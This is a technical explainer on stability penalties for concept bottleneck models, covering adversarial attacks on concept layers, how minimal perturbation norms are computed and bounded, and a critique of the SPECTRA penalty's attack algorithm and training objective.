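# Stability penalties for concept layers: how they work, how their perturbation norms are measured, and what they cost in accuracy

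## Concept layers and the ways they can be attacked

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network classifier with two stages. The first stage turns an input, usually an image, into scores for a list of named concepts such as "curved beak" or "long legs". The second stage uses only those scores to predict a class such as "hawk". The scores form the concept layer, and the network is built this way so that people can read them.

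Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can corrupt the concept layer. Some researchers therefore add a stability penalty to the training loss to make the layer, or the decision based on it, respond less to such changes. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) reports that a penalty named SPECTRA raises the size of the smallest change that defeats a bird classifier from 0.46 to over 4,200, while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline. How much protection this provides depends on what the attacker can alter and which stage of the network the penalty acts on.

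### From photograph to species by way of concepts

Classifying images through human-chosen attributes is an old idea. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a simple recipe for doing it with a modern network: resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a loss that pulls each unit towards the human annotation for that concept. In symbols, a concept encoder $g$ maps the image $x$ to the concept layer $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a classifier head $f$ maps the concept layer to the prediction $f(g(x))$. (Sridhar uses the same two letters the other way round.)

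For bird photographs, Koh and colleagues used a pretrained image network, Inception-v3, as the encoder and a single linear layer as the head. A linear head holds one weight per concept for each class. The score of a class is the weighted sum of the concept values plus a constant, and the class with the highest score wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two concepts and two classes, that the constants are zero, and that

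- hawk score = 2 × (curved beak) − 1 × (long legs)
- crane score = −1 × (curved beak) + 3 × (long legs)

If the encoder gives a photograph 0.9 for "curved beak" and 0.3 for "long legs", the hawk score is 1.5 and the crane score is 0, so the prediction is "hawk".

Unlike an ordinary network, this model lets a user explain a prediction and intervene on it. The prediction here rests on the beak, and anyone can check what the head would have returned for a straight beak. To intervene, a person corrects a predicted concept and the model revises its class. For example, a birder who sees that the beak is straight overwrites 0.9 with 0.1. The scores become −0.1 and 0.8, and the prediction changes to "crane". Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee x-rays, where the task is to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4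 to about 0.3.

A linear probe (a simple predictor fitted to a network's internal activations) got 9% of the bird concepts wrong when applied to a standard network trained without them, against 3% for the CBMs. Explanation and intervention both depend on the concept values matching the real concepts, so an attacker who can break that link undermines both.

### How the two stages learn

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the encoder and the head. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the annotated concepts, and the head separately learns to predict the class from the annotated concepts. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, in the same way, and the head then learns from the encoder's predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

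$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ is the class loss, $L_{C_j}$ is the loss on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concepts. As $\lambda$ approaches zero the concepts stop counting and the result is a standard network; as it grows without limit the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the birds. Their error rates on 200 bird species were:

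| Training | What the head learns from | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | annotated concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | predictions of a finished encoder | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | predictions of an encoder still in training | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | no concept loss | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

Independent training keeps the head closest to the human meaning of the concepts, but the head learns from clean annotations and then receives noisy predictions at test time. Sequential training removes that mismatch, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains, and also limits information leakage, in which the encoder puts extra information about the class into the concept values. Joint training is the most prone to leakage because the class loss reaches the encoder and can distort the concepts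 to improve classification.

The training mode also determines which parts of the model a stability penalty can affect. A penalty on the head cannot alter an encoder whose training is already finished. Under joint training, the changes it causes in the head also affect the encoder through the class loss, which may help or hurt.

The range of values a concept layer can take affects how to measure attacks on it. In the sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues, the head receives raw scores (logits), which have no upper or lower limit, and a sigmoid function turns them into probabilities only for reading. Feeding the head the probabilities instead raised the joint model's species error from 19.9% to 22.4%, although interventions worked better. Sridhar's concept layer has a sigmoid, so its values stay between 0 and 1.

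### The bird dataset and its several concept lists

Most of the experiments use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph is annotated with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The annotations are noisy. According to Koh and colleagues, a single crowdworker with no birding expertise supplied each one, and workers disagreed on details such as whether a belly was red or rufous. They therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows are marked as having black wings, every crow is labelled that way. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

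Many later studies reuse the list of 112, including Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. Sridhar instead uses all 312 attributes but only 15 of the species, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, select 15 concepts from the 112 by how often they occur. Two results "on CUB" may therefore concern concept layers that differ in size by a factor of twenty.

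### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such changes exist mainly because networks behave almost linearly. If a linear score has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, then moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the unfavourable direction shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. When $n$ is large enough, imperceptible changes to the individual inputs can therefore change the score by a large amount.

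The argument carries over to a linear head on a concept layer. Take 312 concepts and suppose that the weights for two classes differ by 0.1 per concept on average. Moving each concept by 0.05 then shifts the gap between the two classes by 1.56, which would be enough to overturn the hawk's lead of 1.5 in the example above. A person reading the layer would probably not notice a shift of 0.05 in any concept. (The figures are illustrative, not measurements.)

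"Small" needs a yardstick. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three usual ones:

- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. A limit on it lets every pixel move, each by no more than a fixed amount.
- The L0 norm is the number of coordinates that change at all.

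The choice of norm affects which attack counts as smallest. In the hawk example, lowering "curved beak" from 0.9 to 0.4 brings hawk and crane to an exact tie, with an L0 norm of 1 and an L2 norm of 0.5. Moving "curved beak" to 0.72 and "long legs" to 0.54 also produces a tie, with an L0 norm of 2 and an L2 norm of 0.3. An attacker with an L2 budget prefers the second change, while one who may alter only one concept has to use the first. The L2 norm also depends on the number of concepts. Moving every concept by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 0.39 with 15 concepts, 1.06 with 112 and 1.77 with 312.

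Attackers usually find these perturbations by following gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

This single step raised the error of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% on handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ and pixel values from 0 to 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size and, if a step takes the image outside the allowed limit, moves it back inside before the next one.

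In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around an image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is evidence about what gradient-based attacks can find, and they acknowledged that isolated inputs with higher loss might still exist.

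### What the attacker changes, and to what end

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights and defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most query the model, or craft the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it transfers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises evaluators to assume the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, since it is unreasonable to expect a defence to stay secret. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls the white-box setting the most common in the robustness literature, because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

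The familiar attack changes pixels to change the class. On a CBM, FGSM and PGD need white-box access to backpropagate gradients through the head and the encoder to the image, while transfer attacks need less access. Because the class depends on the image only through the concept layer, any such attack has to change the concept values, but it does not have to change any of them by much.

A less obvious attack changes pixels to alter the predicted concepts while keeping the predicted class the same. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) built such attacks with white-box gradients and an L-infinity budget. In its example, altering a knee x-ray makes the concept layer predict a bone spur, while the predicted severity does not change. A doctor could then treat a problem that isn't there, and monitoring the class predictions would not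 reveal the attack.

The attacker can also edit the concept vector directly instead of changing the image. This requires knowing the head's weights and being able to change the model's internal values as it runs, which is a lot to assume. However, the edit is the same operation as an intervention, so a system that lets users correct concepts already has an entry point for it. Sridhar's attack is of this kind, although the abstract describes perturbations to input pixels and the paper shows two attacked photographs. The algorithm takes a concept vector and the head's weights as inputs and returns a change to the concept vector. Sridhar never specifies what access the attacker has.

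Zhang and colleagues also flip concepts directly, but inside an image generator, which then produces a new picture for the classifier. The bird in the new picture is different, so a different answer may well be correct.

Mixing up these attacks has already caused confusion. Sinha and colleagues found concept layers fragile, while a 2024 paper by Rasheed and colleagues found that CBMs resist attacks better than standard networks. Zhang and colleagues discuss the conflict between these findings, but both can be true of the same model, because Sinha's group measured whether attacks change the predicted concepts and Rasheed's group measured whether they change the predicted class.

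Sridhar is wrong to call the concept layer a "previously unexplored" attack surface. Sinha and colleagues had already posted their attacks in November 2022, describing their work as the first systematic study of malicious attacks on CBMs. Sridhar doesn't cite their paper. A narrower claim might hold up, since Sinha and colleagues altered pixels and kept the class fixed, whereas Sridhar computes edits to the concept vector that change the class.

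### Two places for a penalty to act

A stability penalty can act on the encoder, so that a small change in pixels moves the concept values less, or on the head, so that the concept values must move further before the class changes. SPECTRA's penalty, as written, contains only the head's weights and the annotated concepts, so it acts on the head.

Making the head more robust to changes in the concept vector may not make the model more robust to changes in the image. In the hawk example, the concept vector lies 0.3 from the tie in L2 norm. Suppose the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a pixel change, is 2. An attacker working on pixels then needs a change of length at least 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 to reach the tie. If a penalty triples the distance to 0.9 but the Lipschitz constant also triples, to 6, the guaranteed minimum is still 0.9 / 6 = 0.15.

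Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained networks against perturbations of hidden layers. When the hidden units had no upper limit, training made the activations very large, so the perturbations became small by comparison. In a network whose units saturate, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input. A concept layer with a sigmoid is closer to the saturating case. Its activations can't grow beyond 1, but the encoder could still become steeper within the range from 0 to 1.

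A more robust head also doesn't help against an attacker who wants to produce false concepts without changing the class. It may even help the attacker, because the class is easier to keep fixed when the head barely responds to concept changes.

A steadier encoder is the natural defence against that attack, but if a photograph's concept vector lies close to the boundary between two species, even a small movement can still change the predicted class. A steadier encoder also doesn't protect against an attacker who writes to the concept layer directly, bypassing the encoder.

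## How the smallest perturbation is calculated

When an attacker edits the concept vector directly and the head is linear, the smallest change that alters the prediction has an exact formula. Write the class scores as $g(c) = Wc + b$, where row $w_k$ of $W$ holds the weights of class $k$ and $b_k$ is its constant. Suppose the head predicts class $y$. Its lead over a rival $t$ is the logit margin

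$$m_t(c) = (w_y - w_t)\cdot c + b_y - b_t.$$

A change $\delta$ to the concepts reduces this lead by $(w_t - w_y)\cdot\delta$, and the rival draws level when the reduction equals the margin. For a step of fixed length, the reduction is largest when the step points along $w_t - w_y$ (this is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality). Each unit of length then removes $\|w_t - w_y\|$ from the lead, so the shortest step to a tie has length

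$$d_t = \frac{m_t(c)}{\|w_t - w_y\|}.$$

In the hawk example, the crane weights minus the hawk weights are (−3, 4), a vector of length 5, and the hawk's score exceeds the crane's by a margin of 1.5. Dividing the margin by the length gives 1.5 / 5 = 0.3, the L2 distance quoted earlier, and the step is (−0.18, 0.24). Multiplying every weight and constant by ten would multiply both the margin and the length by ten but leave the distance at 0.3, so a large margin alone is not evidence of a robust prediction.

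### The nearest rival

With many classes, the attacker can choose which rival to promote. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, describe the region where a linear classifier predicts $y$ as a convex polyhedron, a block with flat faces, each of which is a tie with some rival. The smallest change that alters the prediction is the distance to the nearest face:

$$\rho(c) = \min_{t \neq y} d_t.$$

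The smallest $d_t$ is the exact threshold for removing $y$ from the top. Any change that does so must first bring another class into a tie with $y$, so it is at least as long as the smallest $d_t$. A step to the nearest tie, plus any tiny excess, is enough. No other class can have overtaken $y$ on the way, because that would require a tie at a shorter distance.

The formula assumes that the head classifies the point correctly. Suppose the bird in the hawk example is really a crane. With "crane" as $y$, the margin is −1.5 and the step length is again 0.3, but this step would correct the mistake. The smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer has length zero, because the answer is already wrong. Sridhar defines the minimal norm from the true class and uses the length of the step, which discards the sign. The definition does not treat misclassified samples separately.

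### A chosen target

Forcing one particular class is harder, because the target must beat every other class as well as $y$. Take two concepts and three classes with logits $c_1$, $c_2$ and $0.6(c_1 + c_2)$. (The three-class examples here are illustrative and don't come from a paper.) At the point (1, 0) the logits are 1, 0 and 0.6, so class 1 wins. The nearest tie between classes 1 and 2 is at (0.5, 0.5), a distance of 0.71, but class 3 wins there with a logit of 0.6. The attacker has to move the point 0.83, to about (0.31, 0.46), before class 2 can win. An attacker who accepts any wrong class only has to move it 0.55, which is enough to reach class 3.

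Sridhar writes the targeted problem as a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared length under linear constraints:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_t - w_k)\cdot\delta \ \ge\ \beta_k + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } k \neq t.$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the current lead of class $k$ over the target, negative if class $k$ trails it, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that ensures the target wins rather than ties. The program doesn't restrict the edited concepts to between 0 and 1, so its solution may contain values that a sigmoid layer can't produce.

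A program of this kind has no general closed-form solution, because the solver has to determine which constraints bind. In the example above, only the constraint against class 3 binds. With 15 classes there are 14 constraints, which a standard solver handles easily.

### What SPECTRA's algorithm returns

Sridhar's Algorithm 1, titled "Optimal Concept-Space Attack", doesn't call a solver. It works as follows:

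1. Compute $\beta_k$ for every class other than the target.
2. Compute the single-constraint step, which is the closed-form step above with $\epsilon$ added to the margin.
3. Stack the rows $(w_t - w_k)$ into a matrix $A$ and the values $\beta_k + \epsilon$ into a vector $v$.
4. Multiply $v$ by the Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse $A^\dagger$ and return the result, or the single-constraint step "for efficiency".

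The problem is in step 4. When $A\delta = v$ has a solution, $A^\dagger v$ is the shortest one, but the quadratic program requires only $A\delta \ge v$. Requiring equality forces every other class to end up exactly $\epsilon$ below the target, including classes that were already far below it. An exact solution exists whenever the constraints are linearly independent, which is likely with 14 constraints on 312 concepts.

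Change the third logit in the example to $0.45(c_1 + c_2) - 5$. At (1, 0) the logits are now 1, 0 and −4.55. The shortest way to make class 2 win is still the step to (0.5, 0.5), of length 0.71 (plus a sliver for $\epsilon$), and class 3 is nowhere near winning there. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the pseudoinverse solves

$$-\delta_1 + \delta_2 = 1, \qquad -0.45\,\delta_1 + 0.55\,\delta_2 = -4.55,$$

which gives $\delta = (-51, -50)$, a step of length 71.4. It ends at (−50, −50), where all three logits equal −50. The distance is so large because class 3 has to catch up. At (0.5, 0.5) it trails by 5.05, and lowering both concepts by one unit closes that gap by only 0.1.

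If the constraints are independent and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the pseudoinverse step has the same length whichever class the attacker targets, because the equations for every target require all the classes to tie. Sridhar defines the minimal norm as the minimum over targets. Computed with the pseudoinverse, that minimum is the distance to the nearest point where all 15 classes tie, which may be much farther away than the nearest boundary.

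The size of the error depends on how the class weights are arranged. In the example, it grows as the weights of class 3 approach the midpoint between those of classes 1 and 2:

| Logit of class 3 | Shortest change to any other class | Shortest change to class 2 | Length of pseudoinverse step towards class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6(c_1+c_2)$ | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| $0.45(c_1+c_2)-5$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71.4 |
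| $0.495(c_1+c_2)-5$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 708 |
| $0.5(c_1+c_2)-5$ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71, in the wrong direction |

In the last row, the constraints are not independent and no three-way tie exists, so the pseudoinverse returns a least-squares solution, the step (0.5, −0.5). This step increases the lead of class 1 from 1 to 2 and therefore fails as an attack, although its length looks normal.

When the constraints are independent, the pseudoinverse solution also solves the quadratic program if and only if no entry of $(AA^\top)^{-1}v$ is negative, which takes little computation to check. In the 71.4 example, the entries are 505.5 and −1010. The negative entry belongs to class 3, whose constraint should have been left slack.

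Sridhar doesn't state which of the two formulas produced SPECTRA's reported norms. The gradients derived for training are those of the single-constraint step, so the penalty probably uses that formula. That step gives the exact distance when minimised over rivals, at least for correctly classified points.

### Curved boundaries

The closed form does not apply when the head has a hidden layer or when the attacker perturbs pixels, which must pass through the encoder. DeepFool, an attack introduced by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, handles these cases by applying the linear formula repeatedly. At the current point, it computes every class score and its gradient, and treats the gradients as the weights of a linear classifier. It finds the rival class whose boundary is nearest under that classifier, takes the closed-form step, and repeats from the new point until the predicted class changes.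 On a linear head, the first step reaches the boundary.

For a one-dimensional example, suppose the class changes where $f(x) = x^2 - 2$ changes sign, at about 1.414, and the procedure starts from $x = 2$. There $f$ is 2 and its slope is 4, so the first step is −0.5, which leads to 1.5. The next points are 1.4167 and 1.4142, each closer to the boundary but never across it. This is Newton's method for finding roots. Because the steps approach the boundary without crossing it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply DeepFool's final perturbation by 1.02 to push the point across.

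Linearising a nonlinear head once, at the starting point, can underestimate or overestimate the true minimal perturbation, depending on how the boundary curves. Sridhar states that this method provides "conservative lower bounds", but the same example contradicts that claim. From $x = 2$, the linearised distance is 0.5 and the true distance is 0.586, so the estimate is too low. From $x = 1$, the linearised distance is again 0.5, but the true distance is 0.414, so the estimate is too high.

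DeepFool found much smaller perturbations than the fast gradient sign method. For a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average perturbation of 0.2 times the image's Euclidean norm with DeepFool, against 1.0 with the older attack. Anyone relying on the older attack would have overestimated the network's robustness fivefold. The researchers acknowledged that DeepFool is a greedy algorithm and may miss the smallest perturbation, but they believed its results were good approximations.

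Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) improved on DeepFool in *SuperDeepFool* by using two properties of a true minimal perturbation: it ends on the decision boundary and meets the boundary at a right angle. They shrank DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The success rate fell sharply only at around 90% of the original length, whereas almost any shrinking would have made the perturbations fail if they had ended on the boundary. Many perturbations also did not meet the boundary at a right angle. Adding a step that realigns the perturbation with the boundary's normal reduced the median length from 0.15 to 0.10, but increased the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32.

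Other attacks treat the problem as general optimisation. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared length and a term that shrinks as the image approaches misclassification, and it searches for the weight that gives the shortest successful perturbation. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) keeps DeepFool's linear approximation of the boundary, but its projections also keep the perturbed image close to the original, and it needs no weight. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) adjusts a limit on the perturbation's length. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), it starts with no limit, tightens the limit by a small factor whenever the current image is misclassified, and loosens it otherwise.

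### Upper and lower bounds

The length of any successful attack's perturbation is an upper bound on the minimal norm, which may be much smaller. A certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below a given size changes the prediction, gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds at 0.4 and a certificate covers everything below 0.15, the minimal norm is between 0.15 and 0.4. The closed form for a linear head is exact because its step changes the prediction and the Cauchy-Schwarz argument proves that no shorter step does.

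An attack that fails provides neither bound. It may have failed because no perturbation exists within its limits, or because it searched badly.

Confusing the bounds can produce a false guarantee, even from a sound inequality. Sridhar proves the rule used earlier, that dividing a concept distance by the encoder's Lipschitz constant gives a minimum pixel distance. This guarantees the class only if the concept distance is no larger than the true distance to the boundary. With a Lipschitz constant of 2 and the true distance of 0.71 from the three-class example, the guaranteed pixel distance is 0.35. Using the pseudoinverse length of 71.4 instead would give 35.7, which is not a valid guarantee because 71.4 exceeds the true distance.

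Sridhar's theorem that a longer concept change always needs a longer pixel change is false, and it does not follow from the inequality. As a counterexample, let the encoder map two pixels $(x_1, x_2)$ to the concepts $(x_1, 0.1x_2)$. This encoder is invertible, as the theorem requires, and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Changing the second concept by 0.1 takes a pixel change of 1, but changing the first concept by 0.2 takes a pixel change of only 0.2.

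Two upper bounds are also not enough to rank two models. If the shortest successful perturbation found has length 0.5 on one model and 2 on another, the second model may be more robust, or the attack may work less well on it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) saves queries by using the fact that extra queries can only shorten the perturbations found. If a new defence already looks weaker after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, the method rejects it without running the remaining queries. This is reasonable for ranking models by a fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't establish which model has the larger true distance, since an attack outside the set could break the established defence with a shorter perturbation.

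### How loose the upper bounds are

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored every attack against the best result that any attack achieved on each image. A score of 100% means that the attack always matched the best result. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 models, the top L2 attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), scored 92.9%, while two implementations of DeepFool scored 40.6% and 32.3%, among the worst of all. The scores for individual models reveal more (a range covers different software implementations of the same attack):

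| L2 attack | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model | Model with obfuscated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 48–67% | 48–50% | about 1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 65–96% | 69–96% | 58–79% |
| FAB | 97% | 85–96% | 1–50% |
| Best attack on that model | 99% | 98% | 96% |

The last column shows gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients uninformative although adversarial inputs still exist nearby. One implementation of DeepFool fooled that model on every image but still scored 0.9%, because its perturbations were far longer than necessary. A researcher who looked only at the success rate would have thought the attack was working and mistaken the long perturbations for robustness. Using such an attack to compare a defended model with an undefended one favours the defended model, because the attack may be less accurate on it.

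No single attack performed best in every case, which is a reason to combine them. Scionis and colleagues used seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN and FMN but not DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner or FAB, and kept the shortest perturbation found for each image. They also added random restarts and runs targeting each of the nine most likely wrong classes. They accepted any misclassification from a targeted run, even if it was not the target class. This is similar to the linear formula, which takes the smallest distance over all rival classes.

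They compared this ensemble with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, on 13 models that they had not used to build it. With 12,000 queries per image, the ensemble's L2 results were at least as close to the best known distances as AutoAttack's on 12 of the 13. At the usual perturbation size, measured robust accuracy was on average 1.5 percentage points lower with the ensemble than with AutoAttack, and on one ImageNet model it was 15.5% instead of 20.3%. AutoAttack had therefore overstated the robustness of some models. In both benchmarks, the best known distance is the size of the shortest perturbation found by a pool of attacks, so its gap to the true minimum is unknown. Scionis and colleagues add that their pool contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks and cannot faithfully evaluate a defence that obfuscates its gradients.

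## Penalties that push the decision boundary away from the concept vector

A training loss can include the distance to the decision boundary if the training software can differentiate that distance. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) divides regularisation defences into those that push decision boundaries outwards and those that limit changes in the model's gradient. SPECTRA is meant to push boundaries outwards in concept space. Deep Defense did the same in pixel space eight years earlier, and it avoids a mistake that SPECTRA makes.

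### Deep Defense

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers with a loss that contains the length of the DeepFool perturbation. For each training image $x_k$, they ran DeepFool and divided the length of its perturbation by the length of the image, giving a ratio $r_k$. They then minimised

$$\sum_k L_k + \lambda \sum_{k \in T} e^{-c\,r_k} + \lambda \sum_{k \in F} e^{\,d\,r_k},$$

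where $L_k$ is the ordinary class loss, $T$ contains the images that the network currently classifies correctly, and $F$ contains the rest. For a correctly classified image, the added term shrinks as the boundary moves away. For a misclassified image, DeepFool targets the true class, and the term shrinks as the boundary comes closer, because the image has to cross it to be classified correctly.

The exponential function gives images near the decision boundary more influence than those far from it. With a linear function, Yan and colleagues struggled to find a reasonable balance between robustness and accuracy, because images already far from the boundary dominated the sum and those close to it had too little influence. With the exponential and $c = 25$, the value used in most of the small-image experiments, an image with $r = 0.05$ has over 40 times the influence of one with $r = 0.2$. A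 very small $c$ makes the exponential nearly linear, and in their tests on handwritten digits it produced robust models with low accuracy.

Training is more expensive than usual because each DeepFool step already contains the network's gradient, so updating the weights requires the gradient of a gradient. The gains were moderate, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly:

| Data and network | DeepFool length relative to image, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
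|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected network | 0.111 → 0.225 | 98.31% → 98.65% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.0259 → 0.0532 | 79.74% → 81.70% |
| CIFAR-10, network-in-network | 0.0420 → 0.0558 | 89.64% → 89.96% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.00163 → 0.00243 | 69.64% → 69.66% |

These lengths were measured with the same attack that the network was trained against. Yan and colleagues also tried other attacks. On the small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under PGD rose from 21% to 45%, but the L-infinity limit was 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. The average length of the perturbations found by the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 0.29 to 0.47. DeepFool found shorter perturbations on the undefended network, averaging 0.18, so the Carlini-Wagner attack, as they ran it, was the weaker of the two.

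*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) later reported much less favourable results for a Deep Defense model on CIFAR-10. With perturbations limited to the usual 8/255, the model's accuracy fell from 79.7% on clean images to 0% under both DeepFool and the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. A network trained on PGD examples kept 48.3% accuracy under the basic iterative method. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Deep Defense targets L2 perturbations and its model had five layers, while the adversarially trained network was far larger. The benchmark also did not include an undefended copy of the five-layer network. The 0% is compatible with Deep Defense having doubled the distance to the decision boundary, because twice a very small distance can still be within the attacker's limit.

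### Margins at hidden layers

Deep Defense measures distance in pixels. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, applied a similar idea to the layers inside a network, which is closer to what a concept layer needs. For the activations $h$ of a chosen layer, the true class $y$ and a rival $t$, their loss is

$$\max\left\{0,\ \gamma + \frac{f_t(x) - f_y(x)}{\epsilon + \|\nabla_h f_t(x) - \nabla_h f_y(x)\|}\right\}.$$

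The fraction is the distance formula from the previous section with a sign, negative when the true class leads and positive when the rival leads. A correctly classified sample at distance $d$ from the boundary adds $\gamma - d$ to the loss if $d$ is less than the target margin $\gamma$, and nothing otherwise. A misclassified sample at distance $d$ adds $\gamma + d$. For a linear head, the fraction is the exact signed distance in concept space, apart from the small $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero.

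The sign probably mattered more than the cap in these experiments. For handwritten digits, Elsayed and colleagues set the target $\gamma$ to 200 or 1,000. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two digit images are more than 28 apart in L2 norm, so correctly classified images would hardly ever have reached the target at the input layer.

With perturbations of size 0.1 crafted on an ordinary digit classifier, accuracy was 90% for the best margin model and 67% for a standard one. On ImageNet, under a white-box FGSM attack of the same size, accuracy was 44% for the margin model and 33% for the standard one, with clean accuracy of about 78% for both. Margins at several layers worked better than a margin at the input alone. Since Elsayed and colleagues used only FGSM and its iterative version, these results don't show how the models would handle stronger attacks. They found that clipping the loss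 at a threshold improved stability when the denominator was small.

A large margin at a hidden layer, such as a concept layer, may not protect against perturbations of the input, because the earlier layers distort distances. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) make this point about feature-space margins in general in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*.

They also analysed the Deep Defense penalty in a simplified case, with a linear two-class classifier and a plain sum in place of the exponential. When the classes are equal in size, the constant that sets the boundary's position cancels out of the penalty. The penalty then depends only on the boundary's orientation, and samples far from the boundary count as much as samples next to it.

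Some researchers nevertheless raise the average margin on purpose. Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, do so by adding a linear term to the loss, and report that it can improve both accuracy and robustness. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that deep networks enlarge their minimum margin in a way that shrinks the average margin, which makes them easier to attack. Averaging over samples is therefore defensible, as long as misclassified samples count against the average.

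### SPECTRA's training objective

Sridhar defines the stability loss of one sample as

$$L_{\text{stability}} = -\log\big(1 + \rho^2\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the minimal perturbation norm in concept space. The loss is zero when the sample lies on a boundary and falls without limit as $\rho$ grows. The full objective is

$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda_c L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_y L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{stability}}.$$

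The concept loss compares predicted concepts with annotated ones, and the class loss compares the predicted species with the true one. Both have weight 1, and Sridhar varies $\lambda_s$.

The encoder is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Its 512 output features go through a linear layer and a sigmoid to give 312 concept values, and a linear head maps these to 15 bird species. Training lasts 50 epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 32 images. During the first five epochs, $\lambda_s$ rises linearly to its final value, so a run with a final weight of 0.1 uses 0.02 in the first epoch and 0.1 from the fifth.

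Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder predicts the concepts for a batch of images, and the head predicts the species from them.
2. The concept and class losses are calculated from these predictions.
3. The stability loss is calculated from the *annotated* concept vectors and the head's weights and constants.
4. The optimiser updates the encoder and the head using the weighted sum.

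The annotated vectors are fixed data, so the stability loss has zero gradient with respect to the encoder's weights. The penalty directly trains only the head's 4,695 parameters (312 × 15 weights plus 15 constants), so Sridhar derives its gradient only for the head's weights. The penalty can still change the encoder indirectly, through the class loss.

Yan and colleagues ran experiments in which their penalty updated only one layer. On LeNet, a small digit-recognition network, it worked best when that layer was the first fully connected layer rather than the final one. SPECTRA's penalty updates only the final layer, but the comparison is suggestive at most because Yan and colleagues' penalty measured distance in pixels.

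A penalty computed on annotated vectors also measures distance from points that the head rarely receives. An annotated vector contains only zeros and ones, while the encoder produces values in between. Suppose a head with one concept changes its prediction at 0.5. An annotated value of 1 is 0.5 from the boundary, but if the encoder predicts 0.6 for the same image, the head's input is only 0.1 from it. The penalty is the same whether the encoder predicts 0.6 or 0.99.

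Sridhar increases $\lambda_s$ gradually so that the stability term doesn't dominate before the concept predictor has converged. But the term doesn't use predicted concepts, so the gradual increase more likely helps by letting the class loss position the boundaries first.

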